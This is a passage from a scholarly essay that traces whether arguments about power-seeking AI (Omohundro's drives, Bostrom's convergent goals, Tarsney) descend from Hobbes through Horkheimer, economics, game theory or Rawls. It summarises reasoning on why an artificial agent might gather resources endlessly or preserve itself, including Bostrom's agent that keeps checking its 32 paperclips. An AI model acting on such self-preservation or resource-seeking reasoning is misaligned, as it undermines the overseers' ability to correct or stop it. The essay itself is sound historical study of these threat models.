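Macedo (2016), in *Razão instrumental e vontade*, reports that the first philosophy book Horkheimer read was one of Schopenhauer's, a present from his friend Friedrich Pollock. In a 1968 preface, Horkheimer wrote that studying Hegel and Marx had not extinguished this early experience. He gave five lectures on Schopenhauer between 1955 and 1971, and Macedo argues that his late work connected instrumental reason directly with the Will. But Macedo also warns against trusting the preface too far, because Horkheimer was reinterpreting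 in old age what he wrote in the 1930s. The stories and diary entries he wrote between 1914 and 1918 are better evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds Schopenhauer's pessimism in them. They show that Schopenhauer influenced his view of suffering early on, though not necessarily his theory of reason.

Schopenhauer had also read Hobbes, and praised his description of the war of all against all in *De Cive*. He used it to illustrate the egoism he had already derived from the Will, so it was not the source of his argument. Horkheimer had in any case read *De Cive* himself.

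Karl Marx is the most likely source for Horkheimer's remarks about accumulation. In *Capital* (1867), Marx contrasted selling goods to buy what one needs with buying goods to sell them at a profit. A farmer who sells corn to buy a coat can stop when he has the coat. A merchant who turns £100 into £110 only has more money to start again with. In a footnote, Marx credited Aristotle with the distinction between the limited and unlimited arts of acquisition. He quoted *Leviathan* elsewhere in the book, but used the sentence about a man's worth being his price, not the one about power after power. The best-documented source for Horkheimer's claim that wealth became limitless is therefore Aristotle's distinction, as Marx used it.

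In a 1933 essay, Horkheimer complained that capitalism made people attend only to "the conservation and multiplication of their own property", which harmed society and therefore the individuals in it. In Hobbes's state of nature, people also harm themselves collectively by each pursuing their own interests, but Horkheimer's remedy was a planned socialist economy rather than a sovereign.

The sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) distinguished between action that is rational because it finds effective means and action that is rational because it follows a value for its own sake. In a footnote to *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer compared his two kinds of reason with a distinction used by Weber's school, and criticised Weber for thinking that no kind of reason can choose between ends. The evidence linking the idea of instrumental reason to Weber is stronger than any linking it to Hobbes, because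 Horkheimer discussed the resemblance to Weber himself.

Nietzsche and Sigmund Freud are further sources for critical theory. Nietzsche argued that a living thing wants above all to use its strength, and that self-preservation is only one result of this. This view is closer than Hobbes's to Horkheimer's phrase "power for power's sake". In a 1934 essay, Horkheimer also agreed with Nietzsche's criticism of the view that science is the only real knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Horkheimer took from Freud the idea that people have an inner drive to overcome suffering. Freud quoted the saying that man is a wolf to man, which Hobbes had also used, but it goes back to the Roman playwright Plautus.

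Horkheimer could therefore have written nearly everything he wrote about power and reason without *Leviathan*, so Skinner's condition that no other author could have supplied the doctrine clearly fails. Hobbes may still have been a source, because a writer can learn the same lesson from several books.

### Decision theory and evolution as sources for AI writers

The founding papers on AI drives use the vocabulary of expected utility theory. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed that a gambler should judge a gamble by the usefulness of each possible prize, not only its size in money, weighted by its probability. In 1944 John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form. They showed that if someone's preferences among gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, one can give each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the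 gamble with the highest average.

These numbers do not have to measure pleasure or selfish gain. A nurse who wants to save lives can have a utility function just as a miser can. This makes the theory easy to apply to a machine with strange goals and explains why Omohundro did not need a theory of human nature.

Bostrom uses several tools from the same theory, including "Dutch books", which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone whose probabilities are inconsistent, and a standard result that information never has negative value to an ideal decision-maker. His most useful example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. When it has made them, it can use more resources to check that it counted correctly, then check again. Suppose the chance of a mistake starts at 1% and each check cuts it by nine tenths. The first check adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of success,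 the second adds 0.09 and the third 0.009. If checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop.

As in Hobbes, an agent with a very modest goal pursues resources endlessly, but here the cause is that the agent is never quite certain, even when it is alone. Bostrom likewise suggests that a superintelligence might build ever stronger defences around a small region it cares about, long after it has any obvious need for them. This resembles the wish in Hobbes to secure what one has. But Bostrom supposes that extra resources become almost effortless to acquire, so this agent never reaches a sensible stopping point, unlike the family storing grain against bad weather.

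Bostrom also wrote that gathering more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent competing with others of similar power, for example because they have already taken what was available. He thought such competition raised strategic questions that nobody yet fully understood. If he had been working from Hobbes, even indirectly, he would probably have treated competition with rivals as the case where an agent has most reason to gather resources.

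Evolution would explain why humans and animals want to survive even if they never work out that survival is useful. Bostrom used evolution mainly to contrast evolved minds with artificial ones. An alien that had evolved might well care about food, injury, predators and offspring, and a social one might care about its reputation, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. He then argued that an artificial mind would often have reason to preserve itself anyway. Turner and colleagues also mention biological parallels but don't use them as premises. Decision theory is therefore a much more likely source of the AI argument than evolution.

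### From Hobbes through economics

Someone who thinks Hobbes influenced arguments about power-seeking AI indirectly can reply that decision theory also has earlier sources. The most plausible route runs from Hobbes to the British economists and moral philosophers who explained society by self-interest, then to rational choice theory, and then to Omohundro.

There is good evidence for the first step. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith cited Hobbes by name for the statement that wealth is power, then corrected it. Smith wrote that a large fortune may help its owner get political or military power, but the power it gives him directly is the power to buy other people's labour or its products. He kept the usefulness of wealth and left out the danger from neighbours. He had already criticised Hobbes in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) for explaining moral approval by self-love.

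The utilitarians, who judged actions and laws by their effects on happiness, came closer to Hobbes's conclusion. In his essay *Government* (1820), James Mill argued that power over other people is a means to almost every pleasure, and that the desire for it is therefore boundless. Mill applied this argument about the usefulness of power to rulers and concluded that voters must be able to control them. His circle knew Hobbes well. William Molesworth, a younger political ally, edited the collected works of Hobbes that scholars used for more than a century, and Marx quoted from that edition in *Capital*.

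Some of these writers may have learned from a misreading of Hobbes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scholars now widely reject the once dominant view that he thought all human motives were selfish. This does not weaken the route, because a misreading can be as influential as a correct reading, but it does mean that the idea of self-interest in economics is not necessarily one Hobbes held.

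The next step, from the utilitarians to von Neumann and Morgenstern, is much weaker. Utilitarians thought of utility as pleasure or happiness, and nineteenth-century economists took the word from them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern kept the word, but their theorem concerns consistent preferences of any kind. Its mathematics has a separate history in gambling problems and parlour games, and they could have proved it without having heard of Hobbes or Mill.

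Textbook economics contains a version of the usefulness argument that needs no historical source. A shopper with £20 can buy everything she could buy with £10, and other things as well, so the larger sum cannot make her worse off if she ignores the extra choices. This is the same inclusion as Tarsney's. We would expect to find it in economics if economists had inherited the usefulness argument from Hobbes and dropped the security argument, but also if they had simply thought about money. AI writers have the usefulness argument and mostly lack the security argument, which fits a route from Hobbes through economics but does little to distinguish it from independent discovery.

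### Did game theorists find rational choice in Hobbes?

David Gauthier, in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), and Jean Hampton and Gregory Kavka, in books published in 1986, did most to connect Hobbes with modern rational choice theory. Gauthier compared the state of nature to the prisoner's dilemma, a game that researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, devised in 1950. Suppose Anna and Ben each choose whether to arm. Each scores 3 if neither arms and 1 if both do. If only one arms, that person scores 4 and the other scores 0. Whatever Ben does, Anna scores one point more by arming, and the same holds for Ben. So both arm and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if neither had armed.

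Hampton, in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition*, doubted that this was enough to explain the war. Neighbours meet repeatedly, so each can reward the other for keeping the peace and punish the other for breaking it, and sensible people might then cooperate without a sovereign. She attributed the war more to short-sightedness. She also argued that choosing a sovereign is less like a prisoner's dilemma than like two friends deciding where to have dinner. They may disagree about the restaurant, but both prefer either restaurant to eating alone.

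Kavka, in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory*, came closest to the sentence about power after power. He divided people into dominators, who enjoy conquest for its own sake, and moderates, who want power over others only to protect themselves. A moderate who cannot tell which neighbours are dominators has a reason to strike first, which gives other moderates a reason to fear him. This restates the security argument in modern terms. Kavka acknowledged that he was building his own theory, inspired by Hobbes, and correcting what he saw as Hobbes's mistakes.

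None of these books documents Hobbes's influence on rational choice theory, which already existed when the three philosophers applied it to him. They are better evidence that game theory influenced how people read *Leviathan*. Their readings may still be right, since Hobbes did describe people who make each other worse off by acting sensibly. But game theory can describe his argument accurately even if he contributed nothing to the theory.

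Gauthier did take something directly from Hobbes for his own philosophy, but it was a theory of why people should cooperate. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he tried to answer the Fool better than Hobbes had by arguing that people who are disposed to keep fair agreements do better than people who break them whenever it pays.

AI writers could still have come across Hobbes's ideas through these books, which many philosophy students read. If so, they would most likely have picked up the security argument, since Gauthier and Kavka mainly wanted to explain distrust between rational people. That argument is nearly absent from the early papers on AI drives, which counts against this route.

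### Rawls's primary goods

The closest philosophical parallel to instrumental convergence before the AI papers is probably in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it, their talents or their aims in life. Because people who don't know their aims seem to have no basis for choosing, he proposed a list of "primary goods", which a rational person wants whatever else he wants. These include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social basis of self-respect.

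Rawls asked what people would want if they did not know their own goals. Whether they turned out to be priests or racing drivers, for example, they would want freedom and money. Tarsney's random agent is in much the same position, since Tarsney also asks what would be chosen without knowing the chooser's goals. However, Rawls used his answer to decide what a just society should distribute fairly, not to predict that people will seize as much as they can. His list of primary goods also includes self-respect, which an AI system with a narrow goal might not need.

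Rawls knew Hobbes well. He called Hobbes's state of nature the classic example of the prisoner's dilemma, and his lectures on Hobbes appeared after his death. But he presented his own theory as a development of Locke, Rousseau and Kant, and set *Leviathan* aside because he thought it raised special problems. His account of primary goods rests on the idea that a person's good depends on a rational plan of life. He traced this idea to Aristotle and found versions of it in Kant and the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. In later work he moved further from Hobbes, defining primary goods by what free and equal citizens need rather than just by what rational people want.

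Rawls could have absorbed the usefulness argument from Hobbes without noticing. A simpler explanation is that anyone who has to say what people want without knowing their aims will list things that help with most aims. Philosophers who later wrote about AI are at least as likely to have met this reasoning in Rawls as in Hobbes. Bostrom mentions neither of them in the main text of his 2012 paper, so Rawls is only a possible source.

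### Documents that could settle the links

| Possible link | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbes to Horkheimer, through Marx or Schopenhauer | Reading notes in which Horkheimer marked their references to Hobbes and used them | Drafts that develop the same points from *Capital* or the Will alone |
| Self-interest in economics to expected utility theory | Letters or drafts in which von Neumann or Morgenstern took their idea of rationality from the utilitarians | Working papers that start only from gambling and games |
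| Expected utility theory to Omohundro | Early notes that derive the AI drives from a utility function | A version of the argument from before he used economic theory |
| Gauthier, Hampton or Kavka to AI writers | Course notes or drafts that apply their readings of Hobbes to machines | Early drafts that contain no argument about distrust and credit only decision theory |
| Hobbes to Rawls's primary goods | Drafts from the 1950s or 1960s that develop the list from chapter 10 of *Leviathan* | Drafts that develop it from Aristotle, Kant or Sidgwick |
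| Rawls to Bostrom | A draft or lecture that compares convergent goals with primary goods | Notes that reach the five convergent values from Omohundro alone |

The papers of von Neumann and Morgenstern matter most for the route through economics. Omohundro's language suggests that he probably drew on economic theory, and Smith mentioned Hobbes by name. But these two facts don't connect Hobbes to Omohundro without evidence that the idea of rational choice itself came from the older theory of self-interest.
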